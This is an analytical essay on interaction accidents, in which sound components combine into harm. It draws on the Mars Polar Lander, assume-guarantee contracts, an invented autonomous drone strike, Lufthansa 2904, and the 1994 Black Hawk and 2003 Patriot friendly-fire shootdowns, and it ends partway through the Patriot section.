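# When no part has failed: how interacting assumptions cause harm in autonomous weapons, and how such accidents are investigated and blamed

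## What does it mean for a system to fail when no part of it has failed?

An interaction accident is harm that arises from how the parts of a system combine, and that no single part's failure can fully explain. The parts may be machines, programs, people or organisations. Engineers have studied such accidents in chemical plants, aircraft, spacecraft and weapons, and the subject matters more as armed forces develop weapons that choose their own targets. A standard teaching example is a spaceflight accident that hurt nobody and whose investigators published their reasoning in detail.

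### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999, and it reached Mars on 3 December. Twelve minutes before the expected touchdown, the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere. This pointed its antenna away from Earth and the signal stopped, as planned, but the signal never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board, which reconstructed what happened in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

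The lander was designed to descend on rocket engines and shut them off when it touched the ground. It had to do this within about 50 milliseconds, because it could tip over if the engines kept burning with one foot on the ground. Each of the three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor that signaled when its foot touched down, and the first signal would stop the engines. The Board considered the following sequence most probable.

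1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, the legs swung out from their folded position. The jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal, typically 5 to 33 milliseconds long in tests.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two "touchdown" readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two such readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did. The software then stored the value "touchdown" for that leg.
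3. The jolt died away and the sensor went back to reading "no touchdown". The stored value stayed, because no line of the program reset it.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar reading opened the gate that let the touchdown values control the engines. A check ran at this point to weed out broken sensors: any sensor that was reading "touchdown" in mid-air counted as faulty. The sensor was now reading correctly, so it passed.
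5. With a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and an open gate, the program shut off the engines. The lander, already falling at about 13 metres per second, hit the ground at roughly 22.

This account is inferred, because the lander sent no data during its descent and nobody knows whether it was still working when it reached the last step. The *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, lists other causes that the Board found plausible, including unsurvivable ground, a shifted centre of mass and a micrometeoroid hit on the heat shield. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a sister lander from the 2001 programme in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to have cut the engines early. This test persuaded the Board, which saw "little doubt" about the probable cause, and its judgement seems fair on that evidence.

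Leg tests had shown the false signals, and a clause in the system-level requirements should have dealt with them. It barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres, a figure later changed to 40. But the clause did not mention false signals, and it was lost when the project turned the system requirements into a specification for the programmers. The specification did keep a requirement to start reading the sensors before entry, which was meant to hold the processor's load constant because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. So the programmers had a good reason to read the sensors early, but they had not been told of anything to guard against. A team of more than 50 JPL experts, which reported two days before the landing, had listed a premature touchdown signal as a way to lose the spacecraft, but was satisfied by the contractor's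 account of the software and its testing.

### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the lander in *Engineering a Safer World* to distinguish reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. In her usage, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, there has been an accident but no brake failure, because the brakes worked as designed.

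A system can have either reliability or safety without the other. A chemical plant may make its product reliably for years while leaking poison into its surroundings. An operator who departs from the written procedure is unreliable, but doing so sometimes prevents an accident. The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse.

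Leveson proposes that engineers target hazards instead of reliability. A hazard is a system state that leads to harm under some conditions in the surroundings. For the lander, the hazard was "engines off while still in the air". That state would hardly matter a hand's breadth above the surface, but at 40 metres it destroyed the spacecraft. The fall took a little over two seconds on the Board's figures, so it is also a fair example of tight coupling, where parts affect each other so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to intervene.

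Adding redundant parts, the usual protection against unreliable ones, does not help here. The lander had three sensors, any of which could stop the engines, so that one dead sensor would not leave them burning on the ground. But every leg could produce a false signal, so using three sensors created three chances of an early shutdown.

The claim that nothing failed is open to question. Leveson holds that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified, and there is no evidence of a component failure such as a sensor stuck on. The program complied with the software specification, which asked for a landing event after two consecutive touchdown readings from a "good" sensor and set no altitude for those readings. But the system requirements one level up did set an altitude, and the Board remarks that the software did not behave as intended. One could therefore call the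 software a component that worked but was wrongly specified, which is different from a case of sound components that do not fit together. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) leans toward this view, noting that neither the specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify immunity to such signals.

The case therefore fits the textbook version less neatly. But the gap in the specification did no harm by itself, because the same program would have landed the spacecraft if the sensors had been less noisy or the readings had started later. It was an interaction accident that included a specification error, and many real cases are probably mixed in this way.

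The term "interaction accident" also has to cover accidents in which something small did break, as long as no single failure explains the harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who made the study of such accidents famous after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, wrote about minor failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds accidents in which every part was working.

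### Emergent misbehaviour

Leveson also put her point another way, telling the trade magazine Control that safety is "an emergent property". For accidents, "emergent" is more useful in a narrow sense, meaning behaviour of a whole system that is not evident from its parts taken one at a time. The common textbook definition, which Fromm adopts in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, is broader and counts any property of a system that none of its basic elements has. By that definition the timekeeping of a clock is emergent, since no gear keeps time, and so is the working of almost any system.

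Harmful emergent behaviour has had a name in computing since at least 2006, when the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul published the conference paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. He called for research into how to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce "emergent misbehavior", and proposed to start by sorting it into types. In thrashing, so many tasks compete for a resource that the machine spends its time switching between them. Unwanted synchronisation occurs when parts that should act independently start acting at the same time, as when network routers all send their updates at once. In a deadlock, each process waits for another and none can proceed. In a livelock, processes keep reacting to one another without making progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

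Oscillation, another of his types, shows best how little has to be wrong with the parts. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) studies programs that share resources without central control and receive status reports late. Suppose each program sends its work to whichever of two servers looks less busy. Every choice is sensible given the program's latest report, but the reports are out of date, so the programs all pick the same server, overload it, see the other one idle, and all move again.

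Most of Mogul's computing examples concern slow or unfair service. Some years later, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied the idea to safety. His examples in *On Emergent Misbehavior* include the mid-air collision at Überlingen and an incident in which American fighters shot down American helicopters over Iraq. He also describes two ways a system can go wrong after engineers have verified everything they set out to verify.

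One is an unanticipated requirement. The engineers prove that the system has properties P, Q and R, and it comes to grief over a property S that nobody thought to ask for. The other is an unanticipated interaction. Write A‖B for two components running together and ⊢ for "provably delivers". The engineers show that

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q,

and yet, when all three run together, A‖B‖C does not deliver P, because something C does disturbs what passes between A and B. All three components can be behaving correctly at the time. The lander fits this pattern if A is the sensors, B the shutdown software and C the leg mechanism. Sensors and software together stop the engines at touchdown (P). Sensors and legs together register a foot on the ground (Q). Add the swing of the legs to the first pair, and P no longer holds.

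Rushby also calls this "overlooked assumptions". An assumption is something about the rest of the system or its surroundings that a designer or operator takes to be true, or that a component relies on. The lander's programmers, for example, assumed that two touchdown readings in a row meant it had landed. Rushby thinks emergent misbehaviour always stems from this kind of ignorance, whether of what people will want from the finished system, of everything each part can do, or of all the ways the parts can interact.

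But if ignorance is the cause, "emergent" may mean no more than "unexpected". Rushby asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected, and answers "probably the latter". He points out that traffic jams look emergent until someone adds to the model a rule that fast cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. The jams then follow from the drivers' behaviour.

Students in a Brown University seminar made a blunter version of this objection to Mogul. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, accepted that ants and motorists can produce surprises because none of them sees the whole, but argued that software has an architect who generally does, and that an architect who fails to predict the system's behaviour has simply built a buggy system. A classmate, James Tavares, wrote that his first thought on reading Mogul's examples was usually "that's a bad design".

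The objection holds against any grand use of the word "emergence". Philosophers reserve "strong" emergence for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle, and accident investigation doesn't need that concept. The lander's fatal logic, for example, has six variables and fits on one flow chart. Calling a failure emergent also doesn't excuse anyone, because a design can be bad even when its fault lies in how the parts combine.

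Gomez's premise about the architect is weaker. On the lander, nobody seems to have had the whole view. The Board suspected that the mechanical engineers had not passed on their test results in time, and that the software team had not explained how the software used the sensors. Some faults also lie in the combination of parts even when everyone understands them. *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* cites a cryptographic result as a case of emergence. Protocols can compute certain functions securely when each runs alone but not when several run at once. Cryptographers can explain this, but a tester who examines one protocol at a time will never find the weakness.

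That practical difference remains however the dispute is settled. An engineer can find some faults by checking one part against its specification. Others appear only when the parts run together, or when someone compares the assumptions built into each part about the rest. Better testing of single parts catches only the first kind.

### Autonomous weapons and the search for a culprit

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks. A person may build it, switch it on and choose where to send it, but no person chooses the particular thing it strikes. States have been discussing rules for such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) uses much the same definition in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly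 Autonomous Technologies* (2016), and cautions that planning software that helps to choose targets before launch may fall outside the definition and still contribute to an accident.

Weapons are meant to do harm, so UNIDIR uses "accident" to mean harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, or harm at a time or place that nobody intended. An unintended engagement is the attack itself, meaning the use of force against a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. UNIDIR takes its definition of "failure" from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, and it is much broader than Leveson's. It covers any inability to perform "as intended or designed", whether from a coding error, enemy jamming or an unforeseen situation on the battlefield. A weapon that met its specification in full but struck the wrong vehicle would have failed by the Pentagon's definition but not by Leveson's.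 A report that "the weapon failed" therefore leaves open whether a part broke, the specification was wrong, or sound parts did not work together.

People tend to hear the first of these, partly out of habit. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), when American engineers were developing the Atlas and Titan nuclear missiles in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and no one had yet been assigned the safety of the system as a whole. Organisations that divide responsibility this way will look for the causes of a failure in individual components.

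Another reason, according to Leveson, is that every investigation has to stop somewhere. Investigators work backwards from the loss, and any event they reach has earlier causes. They tend to stop at something familiar, a breach of a standard, something they know how to fix, or a cause that doesn't embarrass anyone important. They also stop at people, because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human being. In 1972, a cargo door came open on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door.

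News reports attributed the lander's loss to one part, the software. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blamed a missing line of code, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, blamed "a software flaw". Neither account is false, since the 2001 programme did fix the fault with one line that resets the stored value. But the project could also have fixed it by starting the sensor readings later or by keeping the lost clause in the specification, and the easiest place to make a repair need not be where the problem began.

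In 2016, UNIDIR observed that international debate about the hazards of autonomous weapons had mainly revolved around a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. It considered this question important but too narrow, because complex and tightly coupled systems have accidents even when the procedures for holding people to account are robust. Deciding in advance which commander will answer for a strike does not reveal whether two of the weapon's components rest on incompatible assumptions.

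## How do reasonable assumptions combine into harm?

No part works under all conditions, so its designer has to assume something about its surroundings. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit built for inputs of 0 or 1. If an input voltage is halfway between the two, the output may fall outside the intended range even though the circuit has no fault. A useful specification therefore has to state both what the part will do and under what conditions.

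### Contracts between parts

Computer scientists write such a specification as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair C = (A, G). A is what the component assumes about its inputs, and G is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever A holds. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a valid implementation as one that satisfies A ⇒ G ("if A, then G") and a valid environment as one that satisfies A.

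In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a component whose assumption does not hold satisfies its contract whatever it does. The "saturated" form of a contract makes this explicit. If M is the set of all possible behaviours, it replaces the guarantee G with G ∪ (M \ A), which also permits every behaviour in which the assumption A is false. A component can therefore do something terrible where its assumption is false, and an inspector who compares it with its contract will find nothing wrong.

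When two components are joined, each becomes part of the other's environment, as *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) points out. One component's guarantee may then secure the other's assumption, and whatever remains has to come from outside. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the rule for n components with saturated contracts:

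G = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∪ (M \ G)

The whole guarantees everything that its parts guarantee. The second line gives the least that the surroundings must provide so that all the parts' assumptions hold whenever all the parts keep their guarantees. In practice, someone must be able to name, for every assumption, another part's guarantee or a fact about the surroundings that secures it. If any assumption is left over, the composition is unsound. The Mars Polar Lander's shutdown software assumed that two touchdown readings in a row meant the lander had reached the ground, but nothing ensured this was true while the legs were unfolding.

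Similarly, a new component can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less (A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁, since a stricter guarantee permits fewer behaviours). An upgrade that performs better on average but drops a guarantee that someone relied on does not meet this condition.

### How assumptions come apart

The checklist only works for assumptions that somebody has written down. Abadi and Lamport observe that engineers who divide a known system into parts usually leave each part's environment implicit, because it consists of the other parts. They need to state their assumptions only when they specify a part for reuse in places they can't foresee. A part built for one system can easily end up in another with no record of what it assumes. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, also trace many missing requirements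 to optimism, a natural tendency to imagine ideal systems in which the software and its surroundings always behave as expected.

Machine learning makes unwritten assumptions more common. *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, a Just Security article on military AI, gives the example of a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. In a traditional program, someone wrote that rule and others can read it. A learning system may arrive at much the same rule from its training examples without anyone having stated it. The article also argues that AI systems "do not fail" unless someone hacks them or they malfunction technically. This is right about a recogniser that meets its specification and still misleads the people who use it. As a general claim it is too strong, because a recogniser that finds 80% of targets when its specification demands 95% has failed in the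 ordinary engineering sense.

An assumption can also be true when an engineer writes it down but become false later. The 300-knot rule may work well over a battlefield without civilian air traffic, but the same rule becomes dangerous once airliners share the sky. Sometimes the military operation itself makes the assumption false. According to reporting that Just Security cites, frequent changes of phone number have counted, along with other signs, towards classifying people in Gaza as combatants. But civilians there often change numbers because the fighting has left them without their phones or service.

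In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby (2011) states the usual rule for components that rely on each other. If one component ensures p as long as its environment ensures q, and another ensures q as long as its environment ensures p, the two together ensure both, "under various technical conditions". Abadi and Lamport show why the conditions matter with two small programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Suppose the requirement is that each program always keeps its variable at 0, provided the other variable is always 0. Then both variables stay at 0, because neither program can change its variable unless the other has changed first.

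Now suppose that each program guarantees that its variable will eventually become 1, again provided the other's does. Each program meets this guarantee on its own, since it would copy the 1 as soon as it appeared. But when the two run together, both variables stay at 0 for ever. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission", because they do not happen at any particular instant. Circular reliance is easiest to justify for guarantees that something bad will never happen, and it can fail for guarantees that something will get done, such as "somebody will check the target". An analyst may forward a doubtful target because the pilot is expected to check it again, while the pilot fires because the analyst has already checked it.

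Finally, two parts can use the same word with different meanings. Concepts that describe the whole system often have no counterpart in its parts. Rushby cites Black and Koopman's observation that a self-driving car must avoid a "collision", a concept that doesn't exist in its brake or steering components. Designers have to translate such goals into terms that the components can handle, such as wheel speeds, scores and time limits. A program can check that a number arrives in the right format and range, but it can't check that the number has the same meaning in the part that sends it and the part that receives it.

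### An invented strike

The following case and its numbers are fictional. An armed drone hunts military trucks on supply roads. It has a recogniser that examines camera images, a planner that chooses targets, and lost-link logic that takes over when the drone loses radio contact. While it has radio contact, the drone shows each target to a commander and waits for her approval. Her role can also be written as a contract.

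| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | Images are as clear as in the trials | Flags 95% of military trucks and 2% of civilian ones |
| Planner | The score is the probability that the truck is military | Selects only trucks that are at least 90% likely to be military |
| Lost-link logic | Silence means jamming, and whoever sent the drone accepts an unsupervised attack | Jamming cannot stop a mission |
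| Commander | A lost link aborts the mission | No attack happens before she has looked at the target |

Each of these assumptions is reasonable on its own. If the drone always returned home when it lost its link, an enemy could defeat every mission with a cheap jammer. The commander trained on an older model that did turn back when the link dropped, so she expected this one to do the same.

The recogniser's makers tested it near the front, where half the trucks were military. Of 1,000 trucks there, it flags 475 of the 500 military ones and 10 of the 500 civilian ones. A flag is therefore right 475 times in 485, or about 98% of the time, and the makers attached a score of 0.98 to it. In general, if a share p of the trucks is military, the probability that a flagged truck is military is

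0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)).

The army then sends the drone to a valley far behind the front, where one truck in a hundred is military. Of 1,000 trucks there, 10 are military, and the recogniser flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags 2% of the 990 civilian trucks, or 19.8, so only about 32% of the flagged trucks are military. The recogniser still catches 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, as specified, and it still attaches a score of 0.98.

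The planner treats that score as a probability. By the formula above, the actual probability that a flagged truck is military reaches the planner's 90% threshold only where at least about 16% of all trucks are military. The share was well above that at the front but is far below it in the valley. Nobody wrote down the 16% minimum, because the recogniser's makers did not know what threshold the planner would use, and the planner's makers did not know how the score was produced.

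A grain truck comes up the road. The recogniser flags it and the planner selects it as a target. A ridge cuts off the radio before the commander can look at the picture. The lost-link logic treats the lost signal as jamming and lets the mission continue without her. She sees the link drop and does not worry, because she assumes the drone is on its way home, but it goes on to destroy the truck.

Correcting any one of several assumptions would have prevented this. If the planner had allowed for the local traffic, it would have used 0.32 and left the truck alone. If the lost-link logic had turned the drone back whenever the link went silent, whatever the cause, there would have been no attack. And if the commander had known what the drone does without a link, she would have kept it out of the valley, or at least away from the ridge. The lost-link designers relied on commanders to keep the drone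 away from places where an unsupervised attack would be unacceptable, but the commander sent it to such a place because she relied on the lost-link logic to stop it from attacking unsupervised.

A better recogniser would not have helped. One that flagged 99% of military trucks and only 1% of civilian ones would be a large improvement, but in the valley its flags would still be right only half the time. If it carried over its score from the front, the planner would still have chosen the grain truck.

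Correcting one assumption would have saved this truck but would not have made the system safe. If the drone turned back when the radio failed, it would still show the commander two civilian trucks for every military one when the radio worked. Each would have a score of 0.98, and she might well approve strikes on some of the civilian ones.

The planner could fairly be described as a component that worked but was wrongly specified. That description fits the lost-link logic equally well, and it largely fits the recogniser's score too. The planner's specification was fine at the front, and it would have been fine in the valley if the score had been adjusted to the local traffic. An investigator's judgement of which specification was wrong therefore depends on which of the others they treat as fixed.

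### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw found in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) that the aircraft had been "serviceable".

An airliner slows down on a runway using wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers. Reversers direct the engines' thrust forward, and spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy the remaining lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous if they deploy fully in flight, so the A320 kept them locked until its sensors indicated that it was on the ground, and the crew could not override the lock. The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kilograms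 on each main landing gear leg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both sides. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed.

This logic rested on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon puts its weight on both legs or spins up the wheels on both sides. In Warsaw neither happened for nine seconds. The tower had warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and the crew came in 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress until the 1,525-metre mark. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway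 at 72 knots.

The aircraft travelled 755 metres in those nine seconds. The Commission estimated that, at its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more than it had. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that it would only just have stopped on the runway if the same braking sequence had begun at first contact, even allowing for its higher speed at that point.

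Several other mismatches led up to the landing. The crew felt the right leg hit and, in the Commission's view, believed that both legs were down, but the computer defined touchdown as two compressed shock absorbers. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but this information was out of date because the storm front was just passing. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots at the start of the touchdown, against a permitted maximum of 10. Airbus's manual allowed 15 extra knots, while Lufthansa's allowed 20, and Airbus later warned against keeping the excess speed until touchdown. Lufthansa's manual stated that landing too fast could lengthen the rollout by about a quarter, but it gave pilots no way to calculate the distance they would need. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into formal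 logic, which helped expose ambiguities and gaps in the description.

The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the braking design and the manual's missing information as factors. *Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, emphasizes the software's specification, which had not allowed for a rare situation: "The software worked, but the system failed." Both views have some merit. The pilots had a cockpit display that showed the tailwind, and they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. But they had added speed to follow a procedure meant to protect them from wind shear. The extra speed helped keep weight off the landing gear, so a lock meant to prevent the spoilers and reversers from deploying in the air also delayed them on the runway. Both precautions were sensible, and the accident arose largely from how they combined.

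### Why multiplying small probabilities misses this

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose each of the four parts in the invented strike, including the commander, fails on one mission in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all four coincide on one mission in a trillion (0.001⁴). This is not the probability of the strike, because the strike needed something to be wrong at every stage but did not need any part to fail.

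But no part broke down. The recogniser flags 2% of civilian trucks, which is its specified error rate. If its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of the next 100 civilian trucks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The planner will select any truck the recogniser flags, and because the radio is cut off in the valley, the lost-link logic will let the attack go ahead. The one-in-a-trillion figure covers only parts that depart from their specifications.

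Multiplying the probabilities also requires the events to be independent, but one circumstance can defeat several assumptions at once. When the army sent the drone to the valley, the drone met different traffic and a ridge stood in the way of the radio. In Warsaw a single storm front brought the tailwind, the water on the runway and the wind shear that led the crew to add speed. Either of two conditions was enough to release the A320's spoilers, but the same weather could prevent both. A fast, light landing keeps the weight off the legs, and on a wet runway the wheels may skim over the water without spinning up. The Commission thought this skimming, called aquaplaning, probably began as soon as the aircraft touched down.

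Even devices designed to catch errors can fail in this way. Rushby analysed a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors receive the same input x, each computes f(x), and a checker shuts the pair down if the results differ. If each processor errs once in a million calculations, multiplying the rates suggests that both err together once in a trillion, and even then their wrong answers would have to match to get past the checker. Using an automated search, Rushby found another way for a wrong answer to get through, even when both processors work perfectly. The connection that distributes the input delivers y to one processor and z to the other, and f(y) happens to equal f(z), though neither equals f(x). Because the results agree, the checker passes on a wrong answer.

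A single fault can cause this, in a connection that may be as simple as a solder joint. One processor can read a weak voltage as a 1 while the other reads it as a 0. The designers can prevent this by having the processors send the checker their inputs as well as their results. But an analyst using a simplified test could easily have missed the problem. If they had replaced f(x) with something like x + 1, different inputs would always have given different results.

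Multiplying probabilities is a sound way to estimate how often independent parts will wear out together. One could try to extend the method by including the probability that each assumption is false, but somebody would first have to list the assumptions and find out how often each one fails. Years of records from the front would be almost no help in estimating this for the valley, because how often an assumption fails depends on where commanders decide to send the drone.

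According to Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines, because it has to consider how components might interact in a particular system. In its guidance *Controlling interactions between components*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers of autonomous systems to provide confidence that they have identified and dealt with potentially unsafe interactions, but the entry on how to demonstrate this reads "To be determined".

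## What do investigated weapon accidents show?

Friendly-fire accidents are useful evidence on how weapons go wrong because the shooter and the target are on the same side, so investigators can compare both crews' orders, radios and identification equipment. They can rarely do this when the victims are civilians in enemy territory. However, armed forces usually investigate themselves and decide how much to publish, which weakens the evidence. None of the three cases below involved a fully autonomous weapon. Pilots identified the target by eye in 1994, a computer did most of the identification in 2003, and in 2024 a ship's captain fired based on what his crew saw on their screens.

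### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling this zone shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, was supposed to control the air traffic. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, reconstructed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000), and Leveson analyses it at length in *Engineering a Safer World*. These were the main steps.

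1. The helicopters entered the zone well before the fighters. They stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way there, while the fighters used a different one inside it. They also kept transmitting an identification code meant for flights outside the zone.
2. The helicopters flew into mountain valleys, where the AWACS lost sight of them. A controller removed the label that had marked them as friendly.
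3. The fighters arrived at about 10:20, and the lead pilot soon reported an unknown aircraft on his radar. An AWACS controller replied that he saw nothing there. When the pilot reported it again, the controller confirmed a radar return but did not say whose it was.
4. The lead pilot queried the contact with his IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which sends a signal to an aircraft and reads a coded reply. The ordinary code did not match. The encrypted mode gave a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing.
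5. He flew past for a look and announced two "Hinds", a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds. His wingman also flew past and called "tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later explained that he had only meant he could see two helicopters.
6. At about 10:30 each pilot fired one missile.

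The people involved held beliefs that could not all be true together.

| Who | What they assumed | What was the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots | No friendly aircraft enters the zone before fighters have searched it | Helicopters regularly did |
| Helicopter crews | The AWACS is following them and will warn other aircraft about them | Nobody was following them by the time the fighters arrived |
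| AWACS controllers | Looking after Army helicopters is mostly somebody else's job | Nobody else on board was doing it |
| Lead pilot | The wingman will object if the identification is wrong | The wingman was relying on the lead pilot's identification |

A written rule required the zone to be searched first. The helicopter units had come to work under an exception to it, and the fighter pilots did not know this.

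The radios, radars and missiles worked. The encrypted IFF is the only equipment in doubt, since the Air Force's investigators never established why the friendly reply disappeared. The mistaken identification was a human component failure, because the pilots' task was to tell a Black Hawk from a Hind. But that failure doesn't explain the accident by itself. The codes, controllers and search rules existed because pilots sometimes misjudge what they see at several hundred knots.

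Snook's explanation is "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from what the written procedures require. Planners write the rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other. On most days the units hardly interact, so the rules seem needlessly strict and each unit adapts them to its own work. When nothing bad happens, the adapted version becomes normal, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the original rules. Then one day the units do depend on each other, and events move too fast for them to discover how much their practices differ. In 1994 they had about eight minutes between the first radar contact and the firing of the missiles.

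This account of the Black Hawk case is persuasive, and it shows that a sound assumption can also become false when other units change their habits, even if nobody redesigns anything. It is harder to test as a general theory. Snook studied one operation, chosen because it ended in disaster. People depart from written procedures every day without killing anyone, so investigators who look for drift after an accident will nearly always find some. The argument is strongest when they can identify the departure that mattered, as they can here. If the fighter pilots had known that helicopters went in early, an unidentified helicopter would have looked much less like an enemy.

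The prosecutions produced no convictions. The Air Force charged the wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide and five members of the AWACS crew with dereliction of duty, and gave the lead pilot immunity in return for testimony. After preliminary hearings, it dropped every case except the one against Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the AWACS controllers, and a court-martial acquitted him in 1995. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, then reviewed the matter himself. He put critical evaluations in the files of several officers, including both pilots, and barred them from flying duties for at least three years.

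### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, and after the shootdowns the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong with the human side of the system.

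In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, drones and friendly fighters, where it is much easier to mistake one thing for another. Using Safeguard's logic in Patriot is an example of the reuse problem that Abadi and Lamport describe.

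The Army knew at first that automatic mode did not suit ordinary air defence, and when it fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles were too fast for a human to handle step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode to engage them. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and he thinks the experience made the Army complacent. In the following years, the Army shortened operators' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced people.

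The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the summary Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the aircraft's flight path fitted the system's criteria for such a missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's crew queried the aircraft by IFF and got no reply. The British board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two IFF modes it should have been able to use.

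The battery was also working alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no direct data link to its battalion headquarters and had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had only their own radar picture and about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

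The faults were therefore of different kinds. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The classification criteria worked as written but were wrong for that war. The battery's isolation was an organisational fault. The crew followed their training. None of these was enough on its own, since a working IFF, tighter criteria or a better radar picture might each have saved the aircraft.

After the Tornado accident, commanders took a sensible precaution that contributed to the next accident. To add a check before any launch, they kept the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again.

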